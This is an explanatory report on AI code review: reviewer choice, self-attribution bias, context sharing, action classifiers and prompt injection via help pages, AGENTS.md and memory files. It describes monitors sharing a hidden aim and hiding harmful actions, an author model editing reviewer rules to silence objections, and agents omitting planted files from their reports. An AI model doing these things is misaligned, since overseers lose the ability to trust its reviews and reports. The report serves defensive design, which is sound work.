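The strongest model run at low effort may give a worse review than a small model run at high effort. Haiku at high effort accepted fewer wrong changes than Opus at low effort and cost less than a fifth as much, but it rejected four of the 35 correct changes, while Opus rejected two. Opus at low effort accepted 18 changes without producing any reasoning first, and six of those were wrong.

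Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong changes, although some of these may not have been wrong in a way that matters to users. An AI model that compared the tests with the original requests judged that only 6 of the 55 wrong changes clearly broke something the request required. For 32 of them, the stricter test checked behaviour that the request didn't require. Without those 32, the sample was too small to show that high effort beat low effort for any of the models at the study's threshold. The study included no reviewers from other developers, so it compares strength and effort but not independence.

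One of its findings suggests that familiarity with a program can be a disadvantage. Opus remembered many of Django's official fixes from training. In reviews where memory of the fix seemed to influence the verdict, it accepted 34 of 48 wrong changes (71%), compared with 54 of 117 (46%) in the other reviews. But harder changes might explain both the reliance on memory and the worse results. Opus 5.5 also judged which reviews memory had influenced.

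Reviewers do better on some other collections of bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on pull requests with known bugs. People had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half came to light only afterwards. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Because the agent was more likely to miss bugs that people had also missed, the researchers calculated that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 86% if their misses were independent. The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's internal repositories, so results on public code may not be a reliable basis for choosing a reviewer.

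### Why comment counts don't measure faults caught

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* shows why comment counts, though easy to get, are a poor way to compare reviewers. The study collected 248,641 pull requests written and reviewed by AI products. The reviewer was the same product as the author in 208,145 of them and a different product in 45,269. Some pull requests had both kinds of review.

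Three of the four products with enough data left more comments on their own pull requests than on those of other products.

| Reviewer | Average comments on its own product's pull requests | Average comments on other products' |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Products usually left more comments when reviewing their own work, but that doesn't show they review it better, because a comment isn't necessarily a fault caught. The pull requests in the two groups may also have differed in size, language and difficulty. Most of the gap came from a small number of pull requests with very many comments, and comment counts in the two groups were otherwise similar.

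The counts also mix useful comments with useless ones. One reviewer might leave five comments about variable names in the shop's refund code, while another leaves a single comment pointing out that the code counts 30 days from the wrong date. The study had no list of real faults, so it couldn't show how many comments were right or how many faults the reviewers missed.

The kind of comment a reviewer makes varies with the AI that wrote the code. CodeRabbit suggested restructuring working code in 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests, but in only 10.5% of those on Copilot's. The difference could come from the products' coding styles or from the kinds of projects they work on.

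Two products can run on the same underlying model, and one product can offer several models. A team that buys a separate review tool to get a different model should ask which model the tool uses and whether the vendor can change it without notice.

### A shared blind spot or a shared aim

A reviewer may miss a fault because it fails to recognise it, but AI developers also worry about systems that act against their instructions on purpose. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes between a system that makes mistakes, one that attempts unauthorised actions, and one that pursues a strategy nobody approved. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and it is now typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another.

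An untrusted monitor is a reviewer that might have aims its developers don't want. Alignment Forum's *untrusted monitoring* notes that such a monitor is usually another instance of the AI it watches, so if one has a hidden aim, the other probably has it too. The monitor might then recognise a harmful action and report it as harmless.

Ordinary error statistics would not show whether the copy overlooked a fault or recognised it and left it out, because a miss rate counts both as unreported faults. A good record on ordinary bugs would also be weak evidence of how the copy would treat faults that serve an aim it shares with the author model.

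monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, write that AI developers now oversee the agents they use internally mainly with monitors, which are often built from the developers' own internal models. They propose that outside evaluators check whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour and whether anyone has good reason to trust it, two questions that need separate evidence.

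A strong copy of the author model can follow complicated work, but it is the reviewer most likely to share a hidden aim with the author. A weaker model may be easier to trust but is likely to miss more. A model from another developer is less likely to have the same aim because it wasn't trained in exactly the same way, but it could have unwanted aims of its own. The studies of bug finding above don't measure any of this. A wrong refund date is far more likely to come from an ordinary mistake than from a hidden aim. A shared aim matters more when the reviewer is supposed to catch an agent that weakens security checks or exceeds its permissions.

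### What speaks for each choice

The author model itself is the easiest reviewer to set up, and the code doesn't have to go to a second company. It may also raise fewer false alarms on code. On Song's Python artifacts, 47% of the same-model reviewer's findings matched a planted error, compared with 36% of GPT-5.4's. However, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors (40% compared with 37%). A fresh session of the same model can catch careless slips, but it is a poor choice as the only check on a strong author model that has already reviewed its own work.

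As a reviewer, another model from the same developer makes the most sense when it is stronger than the author model. A team that writes routine code with a small, cheap model can spend more on the review, where a missed fault does the most harm. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, checking by another model in the same family gave slightly larger gains than self-checking, but smaller gains than checking by a model from another family. If the author model is already the developer's strongest, a smaller model from that developer has little advantage as a reviewer apart from its price.

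The evidence best supports using a strong model from another developer, either as the only reviewer or alongside a same-model review. It may be especially useful for documentation. On Song's tutorials, all six kinds of outside review had a higher F1 than any of the four kinds of same-model review. But an outside model may object to things it doesn't know about. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from their own training, and most of those were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. The author model or an engineer then has to spend time answering them.

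A weak outside model can be a cheap addition to a strong reviewer, but it is hard to justify as a replacement. A team with money for only two reviews would probably do better with two strong reviewers. The evidence doesn't establish whether pairing a strong same-model reviewer with a strong outside reviewer is better than using two strong outside reviewers.

A team can't learn from these averages which model will work best on its own code, but it can find out by trying several. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) compared eight models on 65 planted defects and 69 changes with no planted defect. The three GPT models caught the most defects and also rejected the most changes with no planted defect, although most of those objections identified real weaknesses. The paper's team chose the model that caught the most defects and accepted the extra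 rejections. The shop might make the same choice for its refund code, where a missed fault costs customers money. For its help pages, it might prefer a model that raises fewer objections.

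## Deciding how much of the author's conversation the reviewer sees

The online shop has to decide what its reviewer reads besides the code, whichever model it picks. In the conversation behind a change, the engineer states what the shop wants, and the author model explains and defends what it did. The reviewer can see the whole conversation, only the engineer's request, or none of it. The table lists the usual arrangements, starting with the one that shares the most.

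| Arrangement | What the reviewer has in its context |
|---|---|
| Same reply | The whole conversation. The author model writes the code and judges it in one answer |
| Same conversation | The whole conversation. A new message asks the author model to review its code |
| New session with the request | The engineer's request and the finished change |
| New session with the output only | The finished change |

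A new session removes only the conversation. If the reviewer can open the repository, it still loads the false line about cents.

### Reviewing in the conversation that produced the code

Asking for a review in the same conversation is convenient and takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how this biases the review. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions, such as code patches, on a scale from 0 to 10. They kept each action the same and changed only where it appeared: in the same reply as the rating, in one of the model's own earlier turns, or in a new context as something a user had submitted. Any difference between the ratings therefore came from the position, not from the quality or style of the code.

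One experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects, with tests that show whether a patch works. The researchers scored the reviewer's ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the reviewer rates a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests above a randomly chosen one that fails, with a tie counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that rates at random scores 0.5.

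When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new context, its AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the patch and the rating were in the same reply. This means that, out of every 100 pairs of a passing and a failing patch, GPT-5 ranked about 1 wrongly in a new context, 8 in the same conversation and 11 in the same reply. When it shared the context, it became more generous mainly towards patches that failed the tests.

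In another experiment, the researchers planted comments in the code that steered models towards insecure patches, and kept only the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when it judged the patch as its own earlier work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the action in a new context, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous step. The opposite reversal, in which a model's own action got the higher risk rating, was five to ten times less common.

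Letting a model reason more did not reliably reduce the bias. In a new context, models' average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named them, another model or nobody as the patch's author. So a team needs to move the code out of the author's conversation, but doesn't need to hide who wrote it.

Labels may matter more when the evidence is unclear. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) gave models identical records of a failed task and changed only whether the prompt cast them as the agent that had acted or as an outside auditor. Models tended to blame the circumstances when cast as the agent and to blame the agent when cast as the auditor. The records deliberately had no right answer, whereas a patch either passes its tests or doesn't.

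Khullar and colleagues suspect that models somehow recognise what they have just written. That recognition may be shallow, because *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models identify their own transcripts partly from surface cues. It also found that some models, including GPT-5.2, claim authorship more often when the task succeeded.

The bias mostly disappears when a model rates somebody else's work. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the prompt presented them as its own earlier turn. A team that tests same-conversation review on old bugs by other authors will therefore overestimate how well it works. The experiments used single actions and short prompts, not the long sessions in which coding agents usually work, and not every model showed the bias on every task. But reviewing in a separate conversation is so easy that a team hardly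 needs a precise estimate of the bias before adopting it.

### A second look at the same work

Ratings show how lenient a reviewer is, but not how many faults it finds. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, counted faults, using the thirty Korean artifacts and 150 planted errors that also served for the comparison with outside models. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every artifact in four ways. Song scored them by F1, which combines recall (the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds) with precision (the share of its findings that match a planted error):

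F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an artifact has five planted errors and a reviewer reports four findings, two of which match planted errors, the reviewer has a precision of 50%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 44%.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| A second time, in the original conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
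| In a new session with the request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| In a new session with the output only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

The new session given only the output clearly beat a second look in the original conversation (p = 0.004). It did not significantly beat a single self-review (p = 0.26), and its lead over the new session given the request narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057).

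The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that the output-only session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in each of the three runs. Song rechecked the records and found that the output-only session came first only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%, followed by 25.0% and 23.7%. Song also removed a self-review run because its descriptions matched the script that had created the result files. The revision withdrew the claims that the output-only session beat a single self-review and a session with the request, as well as more detailed claims about where it beat self-review. This narrower conclusion depends on excluding the removed run, because all three comparisons would have been significant with it included.

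Language complicates even the surviving result. The model reviewed in Korean in the original conversation and in English in the new sessions. English may have helped it reason, but the matching program relied on Korean keywords and may have given the English reviews too little credit. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

Song's weak result for a fresh session doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 had planted the errors on request, so it had less reason to defend them than it would unintentional mistakes of its own. Song cites work by Ken Tsui in which fourteen models often failed to correct errors in their own answers but corrected the same errors when a user supplied them.

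The session with the request did poorly, but the planted errors were mostly wrong facts, contradictions and omissions that a reviewer could notice in the artifact itself. Comparing the artifact with the user's request would have made few of them easier to see. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about faults such as counting 30 days from the wrong date.

A fresh session can also miss errors. Song ran a draft of the paper through several. One found 15 errors, including figures in the summary that didn't match the tables, but raised no problems with the references. A later session that focused on the references found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries.

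### The author model's explanation

An author model explains its work in the pull request description, commit messages, code comments and replies to earlier findings, as well as in the conversation. Even a reviewer in a fresh session will usually read the author's case before the code if it opens the pull request page.

An explanation could help, because a reviewer can check each step of an argument. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this with short factual questions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 questions, 23% of them correctly. Several models, including Qwen3-8B itself, then judged each answer with or without the reasoning that led to it. The table gives the results as shares of the wrong answers and of the correct ones.

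| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | With reasoning | Correct answers rejected: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Seeing the reasoning led the weak judge to accept nearly every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it to catch most of the wrong answers it had previously accepted, but also began to reject almost half of the correct ones, perhaps because the reasoning behind them was flawed. When a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers. That case is closer to a modern coding agent, whose explanations are usually fluent and well organised.

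Judges also reacted to how the reasoning read, not only to whether the answer was right. Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements to the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers hadn't changed. The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so a reviewer that can think and run code should do better.

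The same study suggests that a fresh session helps little if it also sees the reasoning behind the answers. In a separate test, 37% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. The model accepted 61% of its answers when it judged them in the conversation where it had produced them. A new session accepted 62% when it saw the reasoning and 54% when it saw only the answers.

#### How a few words change a security verdict

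Even a sentence that contains no argument can change a review. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were vulnerable to attack. They kept the code the same and changed only its stated author, the prompt's description of the task, or the reported conclusion of an earlier check. Each change had a reassuring version, such as naming a principal security engineer as the author, and an alarming version, such as naming a newly hired junior developer.

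The researchers compared the share of vulnerabilities that each model found under the two versions. The average difference, as a percentage of the share found with neutral wording, was 18.4% for the author's reputation, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 33.2% for the description of the task. One reassuring statement was that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly. In tests on C and C++ code, it lowered detection by an average of 25 percentage points compared with the neutral prompt.

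The alarming versions raised false alarms almost exactly as much as they raised detection, so the models became more likely to call code vulnerable without getting better at telling which code was. A change of verdict doesn't by itself prove bias, because it is reasonable to look harder at a beginner's code, but a closer look at harmless code should find nothing. Some models reacted in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 became more suspicious when told that a security expert had written the code, and it correctly changed nine verdicts from safe to vulnerable but named the real flaw in only two of those cases.

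Author labels and earlier verdicts influenced reviewers more when finding a vulnerability required following the program's logic than when the vulnerability had a recognisable pattern. A wrong refund date is the first kind of fault, because the line looks normal until someone works out what it does.

Shahriar and colleagues then put the reassuring signals in places that a contributor could write to. In a simulated review tool, they attached a well-known maintainer's name to a vulnerable change, added a remark about the cost of false alarms to the description, and listed some passed checks in the commit message. None of this text contained instructions for the reviewer. Of the vulnerabilities that each model had caught without the additions, Llama 3.3 judged 97% safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%, GPT-5.2 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 16%.

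A detailed warning to treat such text as possibly misleading cut the figure to 6% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-5.2. For Llama 4 it stayed at 88%, and for Claude it rose to 25%. The experiments used single functions, without the surrounding repository that a real reviewer could consult. Even so, withholding the description is safer than supplying it with an instruction to ignore it. Because earlier verdicts also affect reviewers, a team that uses several has reason to hide each one's conclusion from the others until all have finished.

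### Two working designs

Reviewers of single actions face the same choice, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made it differently.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that examines risky commands before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations the agent requests. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the tool outputs, because they could expose the classifier to text that someone has planted in a file or web page.

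OpenAI's reviewer for Codex checks actions the agent plans to take outside its sandbox, the restricted area where the agent can work freely. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the planned action and a shortened record of the session.

| What the reviewer receives | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes | The relevant ones |
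| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Tool outputs | No | The relevant ones |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

OpenAI's reviewer can also look things up for itself without changing anything, though it rarely does.

Suppose the shop's engineer asks the agent to cancel a stuck refund job. The agent lists the running jobs and asks to cancel number 4127. OpenAI's reviewer can read the list and check whether 4127 is the stuck job. Anthropic's classifier sees only the engineer's request and the agent's commands, so it can't tell whether the number came from the list or the agent made it up. But if the agent has picked the wrong job and writes that 4127 is "definitely" the right one, only OpenAI's reviewer reads that claim and could be misled by it.

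#### What the published rates show

Both companies have published results, OpenAI's in a post by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Auto mode: harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real ones | 0.4% |
| Auto mode: real actions beyond what the user wanted, let through (52 cases) | 17% |
| Auto mode: simulated data leaks let through (1,000 cases) | 5.7% |
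| Auto-review: real requests to leave the sandbox, approved | 99.1% |
| Auto-review: simulated actions beyond what the user wanted, let through | 9.7% |
| Auto-review: simulated injection attacks let through | 0.7% |

These figures can't show which design is better, because the 17% comes from real incidents and the 9.7% from simulated ones, and the two reviewers ran on different models. Anthropic's miss rate was three times as high on real cases as on simulated ones. The 17% also rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 99.1% shows only how seldom the reviewer interferes, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on that measure.

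Anthropic's account is more informative about what to show a reviewer, because the company also tested its classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Showing it only tool calls, without the user's messages, gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these tests. The results support showing the reviewer the user's request and leaving out the agent's account of itself, though they come from a small set of cases.

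In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was, so the missing text was not the cause. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A quick first filter missed 6.6% of the 52 cases. The slower second check, which reasons about the same text, removed most of the false alarms but raised the miss rate to 17%.

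A classifier that doesn't see the agent's side may know too little about the user's systems, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that it may then allow a risky action. Users can supply some of that knowledge by listing the repositories, storage and domains that their organisation trusts, which gives the classifier background that doesn't come from the agent. But the classifier may still share some background with the agent. Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, lists the CLAUDE.md file among the classifier's inputs, so a false line there could mislead both.

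OpenAI's choice leaves the agent more ways to influence its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that people or AI systems testing the reviewer could sometimes mislead it into approving commands, but they don't say which part of the record was responsible. They also warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model can write a request that looks harmless. Hiding the agent's messages would give it fewer opportunities to mislead the reviewer, but the reviewer could still approve a harmful command that looks harmless.

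In systems with several agents, it is harder to tell whose request the reviewer is reading. When one agent hands a task to another, its instructions arrive where a user's message would normally be, so everything in them looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier at the handover, while it can still compare the task with what the person asked for. A code reviewer likewise needs to check the work against the engineer's original request, because a summary written by the author model can repeat any misreading that model made.

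### Faults that depend on intent

Many engineers would object that a reviewer can't judge code without knowing what it is for. For example, code that counts 30 days from the order date is internally consistent, and it is wrong only because the shop promised 30 days from delivery. *LAURA* (2025), a system that writes review comments, gives its model the title and description of each pull request because they help explain why the code changed.

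Song's results offer the objection some support. Errors that would appear only in the artifact's intended setting were the hardest to find. The single self-review caught 18% of them, and the new session given only the output caught 13%. But the new session also given the request caught 9%, and Song didn't test whether any of these differences could be due to chance.

The objection is right about the request, but it doesn't justify showing the reviewer the whole conversation. The engineer's messages usually show what they want, and a team can give the reviewer those messages without the author model's replies, as auto mode does. The messages should include any later ones that changed the task. If the engineer wrote halfway through, "leave gift cards out, we're retiring them", a reviewer that has only the first request will report a missing feature. This doesn't work when the engineer wrote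 "yes, do the second option", because the reviewer can't understand that without the author model's proposal. The engineer then has to restate the decision in a sentence, which also gives them a chance to notice a misunderstanding.

Surrounding code is another kind of context, and a reviewer often needs it. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), the best mix of nearby code and similar past changes raised the main score by 3.76 percentage points compared with showing the reviewer only the changed lines. But *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that automatically retrieved snippets were often irrelevant to the problem and barely helped the reviewer. The paper favours agents that look up what they need.

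More material can even make a review worse. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) had eight models review 350 pull requests that human reviewers had commented on. With the changed lines and a short summary, the models found 15% to 31% of the problems those reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when Kumar added information about the surrounding code, and worse still with details of the tests. Kumar attributes the decline to diluted attention in long inputs, but the fullest version was only a quarter longer than the shortest, so the kind of material may have mattered more than the amount. The human comments also weren't a complete list of faults. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing the reviewer a long conversation is harmless.

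### Output first, request next, explanation last

A team can give the reviewer context in stages instead of choosing one amount for the whole review. It can also save the findings at each stage, so that the reviewer can't drop them unnoticed after reading more.

The reviewer starts with the change and the repository, but without the pull request's description. A script can also remove the comments that the author model added. The reviewer lists any faults and writes down what the code does, including in edge cases. For the shop's returns code, it would write that the program refuses a refund more than 30 days after the order.

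The reviewer next sees the request in the engineer's words. It compares the request with the description it has just written and finds that "after the order" does not match "of delivery". The experiments on test writing suggest writing down the expected behaviour before opening the code, which a separate session can do at this stage. The team then has one description based only on the code and another based only on the request, and neither session could adjust its version to agree with the other.

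The reviewer sees the author model's explanation last, as an answer to the findings. For example, the explanation might be that the code uses the order date because older records have no delivery date. The reviewer can check this in the database. If it is true, the engineer has to decide what to do about old orders, and if it is false, the finding stands. A well-written explanation isn't enough to remove a finding. Witchel's protocol at UT Austin handles disputes similarly, requiring the author model to back its objections with evidence.

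Running the stages in separate sessions is safer, because a reviewer that continues in the same conversation is rechecking its own work, which went badly in Song's experiment. Separate sessions use more tokens, since each has to read the code again. The property company GA technologies already divides its reviews in a similar way. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes the company's system, which starts three kinds of reviewer without the conversation history: one works from the source code alone, one consults outside sources, and one applies the repository's written rules.

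None of these experiments tested the full sequence. The evidence for withholding the author's explanation is fairly good, because it covers judging answers, finding vulnerabilities and approving commands. The evidence for having the reviewer read the output before the request is weaker, and rests mainly on a comparison that narrowly missed statistical significance. For a small change, a team could reasonably give a fresh session the code and the engineer's request together, and withhold the explanation until the reviewer has recorded its findings.

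## Protecting the reviewer from shared instructions and injected content

Even when a team limits what its reviewer reads, the reviewer still has to read the code, and it usually loads the project's rules too. Either can contain text that changes how it reviews. A rule may be wrong, or someone may have planted text in a file or on a web page so that a model will treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection, and the planted text is injected content.

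### Why models take text for orders

Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart, so the shop's payment program can store a customer's message without carrying out any instructions in it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, explain that a language model processes both in the same way. An engineer's request and a paragraph from a web page both reach the model as text, and it has to determine which to follow.

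*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers rank the text a model reads to help it judge which text to follow. OpenAI, for example, uses five levels, with system instructions at the top and tool results, such as fetched web pages, at the bottom. It trains its models to give priority to the higher level when two conflict. This makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a web page, but it still can.

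The ranking also depends on the software that runs the agent, which assigns a rank to each piece of text. Li and colleagues found that text can gain a higher rank when it is saved and reloaded. For example, an agent may save a point from a web page, which has the lowest rank, in its notes. In the next session, the software may load those notes at a higher rank, as if the user had written them. The researchers demonstrated attacks that exploit this on all twelve agent systems they studied, including Codex and Claude Code. Some developers, including those of Codex and Gemini CLI, have since released versions meant to reduce the risk.

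### One planted sentence in the shop

Suppose the shop's payment provider has a help page that anyone can edit, and someone adds an instruction for AI coding tools to leave out the step that confirms a payment notice came from the provider.

The engineer asks the author model to handle payment notices. The model looks up the help page, leaves out the step that verifies them, and adds a code comment saying the provider already does this. The reviewer starts in a fresh session and sees that the step is missing. It looks up the same help page to find out whether that matters. The page matches the comment, so the reviewer approves the code. Anyone who can fake a payment notice can now get goods without paying.

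The reviewer failed because its own research led it to the text that had misled the author model, even though the two models never communicated.

A reviewer can read planted text without visiting a web page. Microsoft (2026) points out that AI review tools read a pull request's title, description and comments as well as its code, and that outsiders can write some of this text. It adds that the surrounding system then treats the model's output as actionable. Instructions inside a submission have changed an automated reviewer's verdict. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which planted instructions steered a coding agent and the automated summary of its pull request left out the harmful change.

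### Mistaken rules, edited rules and hostile text

A mistake in the project's rules can do the same damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a file, REVIEW.md, that goes to every agent in the company's review service and overrides the default guidance. Teams can use it to list things the agents shouldn't report, such as problems in generated files. Suppose the shop tells its reviewers to skip the folder of generated code, and an engineer later puts a hand-edited table of exchange rates there. If the author model gets a rate wrong, no reviewing agent will report it. Adding more agents can't reduce these misses, because every agent follows the same rule.

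Removing the rules would be worse. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports an OpenAI test in which the reviewer made 98% of the required findings about a project's own rules when it had those rules, compared with 58.3% in the control. Anthropic's review service also helps keep rules current by reporting when a pull request makes a statement in CLAUDE.md outdated. That could catch a rule as it becomes false, but probably not one that was false from the start.

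An author model can also change the reviewer's instructions itself. GitHub (2026) announced in June that its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, would automatically use any AGENTS.md file already in a repository. An agent that edits that file may therefore change its reviewer's instructions without meaning to. Suppose the reviewer keeps objecting that the new refund code ignores gift cards, which the engineer has deliberately left out of this task. The author model adds an instruction to AGENTS.md that reviews should not cover gift cards. The objections stop, but the instruction also applies to every later change, including one that breaks gift-card refunds.

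Hostile text differs from both because someone chose it to mislead models and can rewrite it until it works. A reviewer's miss rate on ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle hostile text.

### What planted memory files did to the code

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (October 2026), Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller tested how a hostile instruction file affects the code an agent writes. They call instruction files such as CLAUDE.md "memory files". For each of twelve types of security weakness, they wrote two files that presented leaving out defensive checks as good engineering. One file recommended leaving them out, and the other insisted on it.

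The researchers gave 36 tasks to two coding agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode running either a Qwen or a DeepSeek model. Each task was to fill in a missing part of a real C or C++ program. Every agent did every task three times, once with no memory file and once with each of the two planted files. The researchers then ran the project's own tests and an input known to expose the weakness.

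The planted files had no clear effect on security. The share of secure programs changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and it rose in four of the six comparisons. No change was larger than three tasks, and the researchers would have needed a change of at least six to rule out chance. They also compared 204 pairs of programs written for the same task, one with a planted file and one without. In 30 pairs only one program was secure, and in half of those it was the one written with the file.

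This doesn't show that such files are harmless. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, and even a drop of five tasks in 36 (14 percentage points) would not have been statistically significant. The experiment also covered only writing code under a planted file, not whether a reviewer that loaded the same file would have approved the insecure programs.

#### Whether the agents' explanations revealed the file

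The agents differed much more in what they told the user. Claude Code named the memory file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had added no extra checks, following an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned that malformed input could still cause an error. The program was insecure, and the message would have shown a reader where to look. Without the memory file, Claude Code had written a secure version.

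OpenCode often mentioned the file in its reasoning but rarely in its final message. In 18 sessions, it described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in the final message in only four of them. Noticing the attack didn't reliably protect the code. In one task, the DeepSeek model recognised the file as an attempt to make it write unsafe code and decided to ignore it, but still wrote an insecure program. Without the file, it had written a secure one. Across the 18 sessions, three programs were less secure than the versions written without the file, and two were more secure.

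An explanation that omits an instruction file is therefore no evidence that the file had no influence. Santos de Moura and colleagues want developers to have agents name every memory file that shaped a change. A log kept by the software that runs the agent would be more dependable, because it could list every file loaded without relying on the model's account.

The project's own tests wouldn't have revealed the problem, because between 80% and 92% of the programs passed them under every condition, whether or not they were secure.

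### One agent misleading another in a Google repository

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, August 2026) disclosed that one AI agent could mislead another in the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents. One agent sorted incoming pull requests, so it read text that anyone could submit. Other agents could review changes and had more authority, and only trusted project members could start them. But the sorting agent posted comments from an account with trusted member status, so an outsider who influenced its comments could use it to start a more powerful agent.

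Lisichkin of Pillar Security demonstrated this in a test project that reproduced Google's setup. An attacker who also exploited some other weaknesses could have made a harmful pull request appear to have already passed review. Google strengthened the repository's protections but paid no reward, because a maintainer would still have had to merge the change.

The problem lay in the connection between the agents. Each one's permissions looked reasonable alone, because the agent open to the public could do little and outsiders couldn't start the powerful ones directly. A team that lists what each agent can read and write should therefore also list which agents can start which others. Such gaps can easily return. Within days of Lisichkin's first discovery, the repository gained another pair of agents with a similar weakness, and one of them wrote code and had access to passwords and keys.

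### What each defence leaves open

The table shows how far five common defences help in each situation.

| Defence | Mistaken project rule | Rule edited by the submission | Hostile text on a fetched page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load rules from the approved version | No help | Keeps the edit out of its own review | No help |
| Keep rules where the author model can't write | No help | Prevents the edit | Keeps the author model from copying the text into the rules |
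| Screen fetched text | No help | No help | Catches some of it |
| Hide fetched text from the reviewer | No help | No help | Prevents direct influence on the reviewer |
| Limit what an approval can trigger | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Only the last defence catches a mistaken rule. To find the mistake, someone has to check the rule itself or test the code against evidence that doesn't depend on the rule.

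#### Loading rules from the approved version

When a pull request changes both the refund code and the review rules, the reviewer can follow either the edited rules or the ones already on the main branch. Copilot follows the edited ones, according to GitHub's documentation. GitHub (2026) introduced this in July so that teams could try new instructions before merging them, but it also means that a pull request can change the rules used to review it.

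Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs an agent on GitHub pull requests, used to take its settings from the pull request. An outsider could exploit this to run code on the machine running the action and steal its passwords and keys, according to *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws. Since version 1.0.74, the action has restored these settings from the approved branch before the agent starts.

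OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* says that Codex follows the AGENTS.md file closest to each changed file, but doesn't specify which branch that file comes from. A team can check its own reviewer by opening a test pull request that changes a harmless rule, such as the language of review comments, and seeing whether the reviewer uses the new rule. Because Codex can use several AGENTS.md files in one repository, the team has to protect all of them.

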